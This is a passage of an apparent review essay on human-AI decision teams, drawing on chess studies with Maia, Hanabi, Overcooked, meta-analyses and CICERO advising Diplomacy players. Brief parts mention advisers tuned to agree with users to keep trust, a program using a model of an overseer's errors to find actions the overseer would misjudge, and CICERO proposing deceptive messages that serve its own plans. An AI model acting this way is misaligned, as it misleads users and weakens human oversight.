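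They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the patient has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. But if the doctor and the AI use independent evidence and both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither the AI nor the doctor would ever treat anyone alone, but together they would treat the patients they both flag.

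A person who understood the overlap perfectly would never be worse off for receiving advice, since they could always ignore it. But psychologists have found that people often treat related sources as independent, a mistake called *correlation neglect*, and so count the shared evidence twice.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues work out the cost for a person who estimates a number and wants a small squared error. Let *H* and *A* be the precision of the person's and the AI's information, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. Let *B* be the precision of the background knowledge available to anyone, *w* the overlap, and *T* = *B* + *H* + *A*. The expected squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

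1/*T* + 2*wA*/*T*².

The second term disappears when there is no overlap. With *B* = *H* = 1 and an overlap of two thirds, the formula gives these errors:

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.506 |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 |

From the first row to the second, the AI becomes a better predictor but a slightly worse adviser, because the person has more evidence to count twice. At this overlap, the AI's advice raises the person's error by at most about 2%. Once the AI's precision passes 0.67, its advice helps the person, and above 1.11 the AI does better alone, because the person only adds errors. With an overlap below one half, even a weak AI helps.

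A follow-up by mostly the same group, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), extends the model to yes/no decisions and accounts for how much the person trusts the AI. Some distrust helps when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, because it limits the double counting.

The follow-up also tests the theory on data from people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues estimate that the overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting can't have reduced these people's accuracy much. Their main mistake was giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o was both the more accurate model and the better adviser. Teams were right in 85% of cases with GPT-4o and 80% with Llama.

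### Advice the person can carry out

All of these models treat each decision as separate from later ones, but in a game, a business plan or a course of treatment, the value of a decision depends on what the person does next.

Suppose a player can choose between two lines of play. Line X wins 80% of the time if the machine plays the rest of the game, and 50% if the person does. Line Y wins 70% with the machine and 65% with the person. The machine should choose X when playing for itself, but it should recommend Y to a person who will play on alone, because X would lower that person's chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

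The person may get more help later. If the machine takes over after this move with probability *r*, X wins with probability 50% + 30% × *r* and Y with probability 65% + 5% × *r*, so X is the better advice only when *r* is above 60%. Even someone who nearly always follows the machine's advice can fall short of that threshold. Suppose the machine gives advice throughout, but X needs five precise moves, the person follows the advice 90% of the time at each, and a single departure leaves them no better off than if they had played on alone. They follow all five only 59% of the time, so Y is still very slightly better.

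Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem in general. In their model, the person follows the recommended plan in a share θ of decisions and otherwise does what they usually do:

actual plan = θ × recommended plan + (1 − θ) × usual plan.

They prove that even rare departures from the recommended plan can make the outcome arbitrarily worse than under either that plan or the person's usual practice. A half-followed plan can put the person in situations that neither would have led to. The remedy is to search for the recommendation that gives the best results when the person follows it only partly. They show that this is no harder than the ordinary planning problem, because it reduces to one of the same type.

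The pattern of a person's departures from the machine's plan matters as well as their number. If the person decides once, at the start, whether to follow the whole plan or none of it, the machine should recommend its own best plan, because the recommendation then makes a difference only when the person carries it out in full. A different plan is better only when the person follows some steps and not others.

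### Familiar information and learning

An adviser that always allows for a person's weaknesses may also keep the person from overcoming them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that chooses which information a person sees. The person then interprets that information and makes the prediction.

In one example, a doctor can use three tests to estimate a patient's risk. The correct weights for the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its correct weight to the doctor's expected error, while using it adds the square of the difference between the doctor's weight and the correct one. The error is 0.14 with no tests and 0.2525 with all three, because the doctor gives the first test far too much weight. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore withhold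 the first test, even though it is the most informative, and show only the other two, which lowers the error to 0.0925.

This can change if the doctor learns from using the tests. Suppose one use is enough to learn a test's correct weight. An algorithm that orders all three tests causes an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. If it orders only the two familiar tests, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later patient, because the doctor never learns to use the first test. After three patients, the total error is lower with all three tests.

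How long the doctor and the algorithm will work together is usually uncertain. If the chance of another patient is the same after each one, the algorithm should order the difficult test when that chance is above 64%. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative material as it gives more weight to the future or as the person learns faster. They also prove that some fixed selection is always optimal, so in this model, starting with familiar information and introducing the difficult material later is never better than choosing one set and keeping it.

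The model assumes that the person's beliefs get closer to the truth every time they use a piece of information. A doctor who never finds out whether the diagnosis was right may not learn anything, and then the algorithm would cause the early errors for no benefit.

### Agreeing with people to keep their trust

A person may also stop listening to an adviser that contradicts them too often. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that people keep their own answer when they feel confident, and that when they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident.

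This creates a trade-off between correcting people and agreeing with them. Suppose a person is right half the time when unsure. One AI is right in 90% of these unsure cases, but it disagrees with the person in 30% of the cases where they feel confident, so they follow its advice only 70% of the time when unsure. They are then right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of the unsure cases. Another AI is right in only 80% of the unsure cases but never contradicts the person when they feel confident. The person always follows its advice when unsure, so they are right in 80% of those cases.

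Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that a single model generally can't be the best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. Under their assumptions, as a model approaches the maximum possible agreement, further agreement reduces its ability to correct people at a rate that grows without limit. They propose training one model to agree and another to correct, then showing the person the answer of whichever is more confident.

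They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the human decisions using the error patterns and confidence of real people who had labelled 500 of the images. Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

| Adviser | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
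| Trained to agree when people are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to be right when people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained to be right when people are unsure is almost nine points less accurate than the standard one, yet it gives slightly better results as an adviser. The switching system forms the best team with a person, but it is also by far the most accurate system alone and would do even better without the person. So its success is weak evidence that accuracy and good advice conflict.

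The model also assumes that confident people never change their minds, so contradicting them can only reduce their trust. In reality, some of them might listen, and an adviser that repeats mistakes they are confident about does them harm that the model leaves out. Such an adviser would be especially bad for an overseer, who may need to hear about those mistakes.

An adviser can also stay silent instead of agreeing. Wolczynski and colleagues train advisers for the value they add to a particular person's decisions, minus the time the person spends resolving disagreements. Their method estimates how accurate the person is, how likely they are to accept contradictory advice, and how much time a disagreement takes, and it withholds advice that isn't worth that time.

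In a simplified version with a yes/no question, suppose the AI is right with probability *p* when it contradicts the person, and the person accepts its advice with probability *r*. The advice then adds *r* × (2*p* − 1) correct decisions on average, which is 0.12 when *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3. The AI should speak only if that gain is worth more than the time the person spends thinking again. If the person rejects every disagreement, *r* is zero, so the best adviser would say nothing and save them that time.

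In simulations that combined real datasets with models of human behaviour, Wolczynski and colleagues found that such advisers added more value than the alternatives. The kinds of adviser used most often in practice caused the greatest losses compared with letting the person decide without advice.

### When the most accurate model is also the best adviser

Whether the rankings differ depends on what the person does with the advice. For models A and B, the number of correct decisions out of 100 would be:

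| What the person does | With model A | With model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts all advice | 90 | 88 |
| Rejects every disagreement | 75 | 75 |
| Accepts advice in recognisable cases where it is reliable, and otherwise decides alone | 90 | 95 |
| Checks each answer for free, and decides alone if it is wrong | 97.5 | 97 |

If the person always defers, the most accurate AI is also the best adviser, because the team's performance is the AI's. If the person never changes their mind, no adviser can improve the team's performance. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), readiness to accept advice is an advantage when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can be a disadvantage when the person is more accurate.

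A is also the better adviser when the person can check every answer effortlessly and without error. The person then keeps all 90 of A's correct answers, or all 88 of B's, and gets three quarters of the remaining cases right alone. B's advantage came from helping the person guess which of its answers were wrong, and someone who can check them all doesn't need that help.

B would remain the better adviser even if the person were more rational. The person who gets 95 with B already uses both models as well as they can, and does better with B because the person can tell when to ignore it.

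For single decisions, the possible advantage of a less accurate adviser shrinks as AI improves. Model A is wrong in ten of the 100 cases, so no other adviser can beat it by more than ten cases if the person accepts all of A's advice. If A were right in 99 cases, no other adviser could beat it by more than one. The advantage need not shrink when the person has to carry out a plan. A stronger machine might win with line X 99% of the time, but the person who has to play on alone would still win only 50%.

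## Experiments in which a strong program shares a task with a weaker partner

Chess is a good place to test whether a strong player's best move can be wrong for a weaker partner who has to continue the game. The test needs thousands of games, far more than amateurs would be willing to play, so Hamade and colleagues used Maia, a program that imitates them.

### Maia, a program that plays like an amateur

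*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program that predicts the move a person would make, whereas an ordinary engine looks for the best one. Maia has nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games between players of about that rating on Lichess, where the average rating is 1525.

Chess websites already offered weaker opponents, mostly by limiting how many moves ahead an engine can search. To test whether this makes an engine play more like a person, the researchers collected about 500,000 positions from human games at each of the nine levels and had various programs predict the next move.

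| Program | Human moves predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish, a traditional engine, at various search depths | 33–41% |
| Leela, an engine that learned by self-play, at various stages of training | at most 46% |
| Maia | 46–53% |

Weakening Stockfish made it lose more games but did not make it play like a weak human. At every search depth, it predicted the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, the version that searched deepest predicted moves best, although it plays far better than they do. Leela didn't match any particular level either. One version predicted 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. But each version of Maia was most accurate for players close to the level of those it had learned from.

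A likely reason is that engines and people make different mistakes. An engine that searches three moves ahead finds every capture within those moves and nothing after them. An amateur may overlook a simple capture but carry out a familiar plan that takes ten moves. Maia does not search, because even a little search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

Maia still fails to predict about half of players' moves, partly because players of the same strength often choose different moves in the same position. It is a rough model of how amateurs in general play.

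### Two shared games

In the experiments by Hamade and colleagues, each team paired a strong program with the weakest version of Maia, which learned from the games of players in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The strong program on the opposing team was Leela. The researchers limited its search but estimate that it still played at a rating of about 3050, higher than any human's.

In the first game, *stochastic tag team*, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the two can't consult. In the second, *hand and brain*, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) decides which one to move and where. People also play hand and brain, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often picks inferior moves because they suit a weaker hand.

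The researchers built three kinds of program to lead the other team.

The *tree agent* adds a search like AlphaGo's to Maia. It explores how the game might continue if everyone played like Maia, and nothing in it is superhuman.

The *expector* calculates what is likely to happen after each of its options. In tag team, it considers the four possible results of the next two coin flips, which decide who moves next for the opponents and then for its own team. With S for a strong player and J for a junior one, it picks the move *m* with the highest value of

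¼ × [*w*(*m*, SS) + *w*(*m*, SJ) + *w*(*m*, JS) + *w*(*m*, JJ)],

where *w* is its team's chance of winning, as estimated by Leela. It needs a model of every other player to do this. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.

The *attuned agent* is a copy of Leela trained further on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The researchers generated 10,000 such games for each version.

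The table shows the share of points each program scored, counting a draw as half a win. (The paper gives two slightly different figures for some hand-and-brain results, which appear here as ranges.)

| Program | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55.0–56.5% | 14.0% |
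| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0–56.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia as leader | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three programs led better teams than Leela did but lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. The tree agent was the best brain, even though it scored almost nothing when playing alone against Leela. Weakness itself was not an advantage, since teams led by Maia, which is weaker still, lost badly in both games.

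The main results have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain why teams led by Leela, by far the best player alone, did worse than teams led by the other three.

### Helping the partner and trapping the opponent

To see where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered its team's chance of winning, again by Leela's estimate. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves lowered that chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. Its junior partner's moves lowered it by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The expector's moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

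Some of that gain came from helping its partner and some from setting problems for the weak opponent. The opposing Maia's moves were 1.38 points worse when they came straight after a move by the expector than after a move by its junior partner. Leela's moves had no such effect. The expector's moves also improved its own partner's next move, by 1.88 points if Leela had moved in between and by 0.61 if the opposing Maia had.

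The researchers then built one version of the expector that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The trapping version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%. The second figure is more relevant to advice, because someone who asks for a diagnosis or a route usually has no weak opponent to trap. It is lower than the main result of 66.5%, but the helping version still beat Leela.

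The same model of a weak player's mistakes served both purposes. If the weaker party were an overseer, a program could use such a model to find actions the overseer would misjudge.

Hand and brain shows what can happen when a partner receives only part of a plan. When Leela was the brain against the tree agent's team, there were four possibilities:

| What happened when Leela named a piece | Share of moves | Effect on the chance of winning, compared with Maia's own choice |
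| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wanted the same move | 44% | none |
| Both wanted the same type of piece, but different moves | 15% | none |
| Maia switched to the move Leela had in mind | 20% | +5.4 points |
| Maia had to drop its own move, and chose one that Leela did not have in mind | 21% | −2.0 points |

So about a fifth of the time, Maia would have done better without the advice. With the tree agent as brain, this happened on only 14% of moves, and the two would have picked the same move 60% of the time. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Maia playing with no brain scored only 40% against Leela's team. The tree agent also gained because its opponents made bigger mistakes. After it had steered its hand to a different move, the opponents' reply lost them 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after Leela had done the same.

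### A test of interpretability

Hamade and colleagues propose these games as a test of interpretability. They define a strong player's action as interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find an effective follow-up. Unlike asking the program for an explanation, the test works in positions where no short explanation exists, and it produces a number that researchers can compare across programs.

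However, the test measures what the partner can do next, not what it understands. Maia may do well after a move simply because the position is easy to play. An easy position is enough for a person who has to take over, and the researchers compare tag team to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand control to its driver at any moment. But an overseer who has to decide whether the action should have been allowed also needs to understand it.

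The result also depends on the partner. When the researchers replaced both juniors with the strongest version of Maia, the expector designed for the weakest version scored 53.0% in tag team instead of 66.5%, and the tree agent fell to 41.5%. They suspect these programs were playing inferior moves to set traps, which the stronger junior avoided. Programs designed for the stronger junior still beat Leela's team when paired with the weaker one, but by a smaller margin.

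The partner's style matters too. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it was about as strong as the weakest Maia, then used it as the junior on both teams. The expector designed for Maia scored 44.0%, while one designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0%. An adviser designed only around its user's skill level may therefore suit that user badly.

Differences between people seem to be less of a problem. The researchers paired 23 versions of Maia, each imitating a particular Lichess player, with an expector that used only the general model for that player's rating. The expector's team had a median score of 53.3% and was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. Using a model of the individual player still helped a lot. For one player rated 1650, it raised the score from 57% to 68%.

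### Overcooked

None of these partners were people. Researchers have run more experiments with human partners in simpler cooperative games, including one based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained some programs only with themselves or with similar programs. These did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a program that imitated human players. A program that had trained alongside a separate imitation of human players did much better. The pattern was the same but weaker when real people took the partner's place.

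Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play, which can produce a Go champion, can also produce a poor teammate. In a contest, a program that plans for a perfect opponent loses nothing when the opponent makes a mistake, and may gain. In their example, it chooses a branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the program chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. AlphaGo could therefore safely plan for a perfect opponent, but an adviser that plans for a perfect user makes that user's mistakes do more harm.

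The early programs also got stuck easily when a person did something unexpected, such as leaving plates on several counters. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that they may stand in a corner or keep picking up an onion and putting it down again, although they can do every step needed to make more soup. Even programs trained with a model of human play had this problem.

Later methods train a program with many different partners, so that it can't rely on one partner's habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such program, CoMeDi, with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. They scored higher with CoMeDi than people did on average with an expert human partner. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with programs that had trained with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. The programs worked well with people, but human-program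 teams generally scored lower than teams of two programs, which the paper attributes to differences in the people's experience.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a population of programs by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new program to cooperate with all of them. The new program also had to predict what would happen next, which depended partly on its partner's actions.

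In the human test, 73 people played one short game with each of six programs in random order. The new program scored highest, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never seen the two kitchens in the test, while four of the other five had trained in them. The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the program's internal state, though they tested this with AI partners.

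Self-play is therefore no longer the standard to beat in Overcooked, and programs can learn to work well with strangers. But the game involves moving around a kitchen and dividing up simple jobs. People can see what their partner is doing, and no program has a strategy as deep as those of Go or chess engines.

### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is difficult because players must work out what a partner's actions mean. They cooperate to stack cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. A good player therefore considers why the partner gave one hint rather than another.

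Programs that train together can develop private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention some that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learning programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners in games with 29 people. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned by a method meant to avoid private codes, and it held the record for playing with unfamiliar programs. Each person played three games with each partner without knowing which was which.

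The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Even the three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, compares in its account of the study Other-Play's odd moves to AlphaGo's move 37.

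*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight partners, one of which played at random. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the partner was 0.35. Without the random player it was only 0.20, which means that scores account for about 4% of the variation in ratings. However, each person's score with a partner came from only three games, so luck with the cards would weaken any correlation.

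In this larger study, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings, so the strong preference in 2021 may have been partly due to that study's players, who were mostly experienced. People evidently don't object to learned partners as such, since some of the highest ratings went to another kind of learned program, which starts from what the cards and hints literally show rather than from private conventions.

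Visible mistakes seemed to matter more than their effect on the score would suggest. Siu and colleagues estimate that if a program discarded a card it knew to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points out of 35. That estimate goes beyond their data, because no program except the random player did this more than about 0.5% of the time. People could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Only 13% of the discards they flagged were cards the program knew to be playable. Many of the other moves they questioned may have been sound.

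The researchers conclude that designers should train programs to avoid moves that merely look irrational, or warn people about them beforehand. Avoiding such moves might make a program more popular but rule out its best ideas. A low rating does not show that a partner is unhelpful, because people who liked SmartBot better did not score higher with it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced questionnaires that measure how cooperative a partner seems separately from how well the team performs.

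A program can also learn to play Hanabi well with people without much human data. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, recorded 376 of his own decisions and built a program that made the same choice as he did 64% of the time. He then adjusted a second program to score well with the first. In a contest where 21 people played with seven programs, the second program averaged 16.5 points, about four more than a leading learned program.

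Kantack's program differed from him in taking over more of the discarding, which it did better than people do, and in doing more to make sure its partner knew which cards to play. It had averaged more than 20 points with two people during development, so some of its success did not carry over to strangers.

### What simulated partners leave out

Maia and similar programs let researchers run thousands of games, but they leave out much of what happens when a person takes advice.

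The chess experiments leave out persuasion. In tag team, the partners can't communicate, and in hand and brain, the hand has to move the piece that the brain names. A person advised by a program could ask for a reason, and the answer could persuade them to make a bad move as well as a good one. The experiments therefore isolate the case where good advice fails because the partner can't follow it up with good moves, and exclude the case where the partner rejects it.

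They also leave out learning, since Maia plays the hundredth game with a partner as it played the first. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose between the first set of games and the second, which the researchers attributed to people adapting. Such adaptation could favour a program like Leela if its partner gradually learned to handle the positions it creates. It may also partly explain why Carroll and colleagues found a smaller gap with real people than with simulated ones.

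Maia doesn't get tired or upset. Its training data also included little play under time pressure, because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out very fast games and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Tired or hurried people may need simpler positions than their rating suggests, and a program that learned from Maia would not have learned when to provide them.

Finally, a human partner can stop cooperating, which Maia never does. Some of the people who played Hanabi with Other-Play gave up on it, including one who complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Several reported a low mental workload because they had given up, which might have looked like a good sign to a researcher who saw only the workload figures. A strong program that plays odd moves could lose a human partner's cooperation in this way, even if every move would have worked well with Maia.

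## Experiments in which people decide with a machine's advice

In most experiments on decision support, people, unlike Maia, can reject the advice. Researchers compare how well people decide with and without a program's suggestions. The more informative experiments also measure how well the program decides alone, to show whether people improved on its decisions or made them worse.

### The average over many experiments

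*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone.

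The researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores so that they could compare very different tasks. On average, a person working with an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be 2.3 points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies. This time AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By late October 2026 the new analysis covered 420 papers and showed the same pattern. In the table, a plus sign means the person with the AI did better.

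| Experiments | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 analysis, all | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2024 analysis, person better than AI | (the same comparison) | +0.46 |
| 2024 analysis, AI better than person | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| 2026 analysis, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 rests on far less evidence than the +0.53. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't show whether people improved on the AI's own performance. When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. Choosing the better of two measured scores also overstates it a little, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance.

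Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people judged hotel reviews and classified images of birds, using the same interface and equally accurate programs for both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

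People would get 69% on the hotel reviews if they followed the AI in about 78% of cases, picked at random. Following it at random could never get them to 90% on the birds, because a random mix of their own answers and the AI's can't be more accurate than the better of the two. They must have had some sense of when the AI was wrong about the birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. It probably also matters that the person has the last word. Suppose people keep their own answer unless the program's looks clearly better, and in every 100 cases they change four wrong answers to right ones and one right answer to a wrong one. On the birds they would rise from 81 to 84, beating both the program and their own score without it. On the hotel reviews the same changes would take them from 55 to 58, still far below the program's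 73. A person can beat a weaker program by fixing a few of their own mistakes, but to beat a stronger one they have to accept nearly everything it gets right and still catch some of what it gets wrong.

### Hints that name the move and hints that don't

About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. These results are weak evidence about strategy, where a good decision may be useless to someone who can't follow it up. Chess experiments come closer to the problem that move 37 raised.

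In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with official master titles. The players played whole games. In some, a program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as critical but suggested no move. In the rest, the players had no help.

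When the program named the best move, players improved more at that moment than when it only raised an alert. But on the following moves, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. After only an alert, they thought harder about the critical move and also played better afterwards. Both kinds of hint were still better than none.

The researchers call the slump after a best-move hint the "uncharted waters" effect. One explanation is that the move leads to a position that is too difficult for the player, as Hamade and colleagues found with Maia. The other, which Poulidis and colleagues favour, is that the player has stopped thinking. Players decided quickly when the program gave them the move, and one participant wrote in a comment quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

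These explanations call for different remedies. An alert helps a lazy player by making them do some of the work, but a player who can't handle the resulting position needs a different move. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing players who reached the same position by the same move, some of whom found it themselves and some of whom got it from the program. If both groups then struggled equally, the cause would be the position. If only those who were given the move struggled, they probably hadn't worked out the continuation that made it good.

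A player who gets an alert knows that a strong move exists, and will search for longer than in an ordinary game, where most positions don't justify the effort. For experts, the alerts provided over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Weaker players got less from the alerts, so they have the most need to see the move itself, but they are also the least likely to know what to do after it.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, try to help such players by choosing a different move. Using 256 million positions from games on Lichess, they trained a network to predict what a player of a given rating will do and how the game is likely to end. For a player in position *s*, let V(*s*) be the expected result if the player carries on as usual, and Q(*s*, *a*) the expected result if the player makes move *a* now and carries on as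 usual after that. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The best single piece of advice is the move with the highest Q, and its benefit is

max over *a* of Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

The best move by this measure may be simpler than the engine's top choice, which the player might not be able to follow up. The formula also helps decide when to give advice: if the assistant may help only once, it should wait for the position where the benefit is largest, which may not be the one where the most is at stake by an engine's evaluation.

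The rule is exact only for a single intervention, since further help later in the game would change what happens after the move. In simulations, it still beat suggestions from Stockfish at every level of skill when interventions were few, and it kept its lead over the simpler methods even when the assistant could step in on half the moves. In a test with 20 people, who played 600 games, it significantly improved the results of weak and middling players and did as well as the engine's moves for strong players. This is consistent with the idea that the engine's top move is wrong only for people who can't follow it up. But the theory assumes that players make whatever move the assistant chooses, so it leaves out the difficulty of persuading them.

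Better hints during a game can also make the player learn less. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, from Poulidis's research site, describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. All of them received alerts at critical positions and saw the best move afterwards if they had missed it. Some students also had a button that revealed the best move on demand. Students with the button improved by 30%, and those without it by 64%. The button did the most harm in positions that the students could have solved with some effort. Part of the gap may reflect less practice, because students with the button also finished fewer training games.

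### A Diplomacy champion as adviser

In chess, everyone agrees that the engine's advice is good, but in the board game Diplomacy, the value of a move also depends on what players have promised each other. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player wins by holding more than half the points on the board. CICERO, a program that Meta released in 2022, negotiates in ordinary English and plays better than most people. It does well because it chooses strong moves, and human players are still better at negotiating.

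Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned CICERO into an adviser. It saw the game from a player's position and suggested the moves it would make and the messages it would send. Whenever the player sent a message, it revised its advice. Forty-one people took part in 12 games, some veterans and others newcomers who didn't know the rules. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each person move advice, message advice, both or neither.

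| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These rates probably understate how willing people were to take advice, because one turn could produce several versions of the same advice. Players also reworded suggested messages, and newcomers' first plans for a turn already shared 80% of their moves with the program's. That overlap fell by about a tenth before the turn ended, so newcomers weren't simply copying the program.

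Advice helped a little. Going without it lowered a player's predicted gain by about 0.05 points a turn, or one point in 20 turns. Players gained most when they had advice on both moves and messages, while message advice alone slightly reduced their gains. In five games where newcomers had both kinds, only one newcomer was knocked out, although three or four players usually are in a game of Diplomacy. In the other four games, the newcomers finished with more points than they started with.

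Twelve games is a small sample, and these effects are small. But Gu and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so its measured benefit includes anything people gained from reading suggestions they didn't follow. For example, a suggested attack can alert a player to a weak border even if they defend it another way. A measure of reliance that counts only accepted advice would miss this benefit.

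The people were also playing against CICERO itself, which won eight of the 12 games. These wins don't show that CICERO is much better as a player than as an adviser, because each game had only two to five human players. If CICERO filled the remaining seats, it held about half of all the seats and would have won around six games even if it played no better than the people.

CICERO's strength as a player caused one weakness in its advice. It might advise a player who had just proposed an alliance to attack the new ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the program was recommending moves that suited its own plans. Such a move may be excellent for a player who intends to break the alliance but bad for one who wants to keep it.

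In one game, the person playing Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. CICERO suggested messages that feigned innocence and deflected the blame. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for support instead, and held the city. Current language models may well write better messages than CICERO did, so the finding that its message advice alone was harmful may not apply to them. But if they followed the same plan as CICERO, their messages would still promote a plan that the player doesn't share.

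### Doctors and what the program can't see

In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors working with an AI outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone only where the doctors had been at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. This was the case even though doctors often have information about a patient that a diagnostic program lacks, which should help them improve on its advice.

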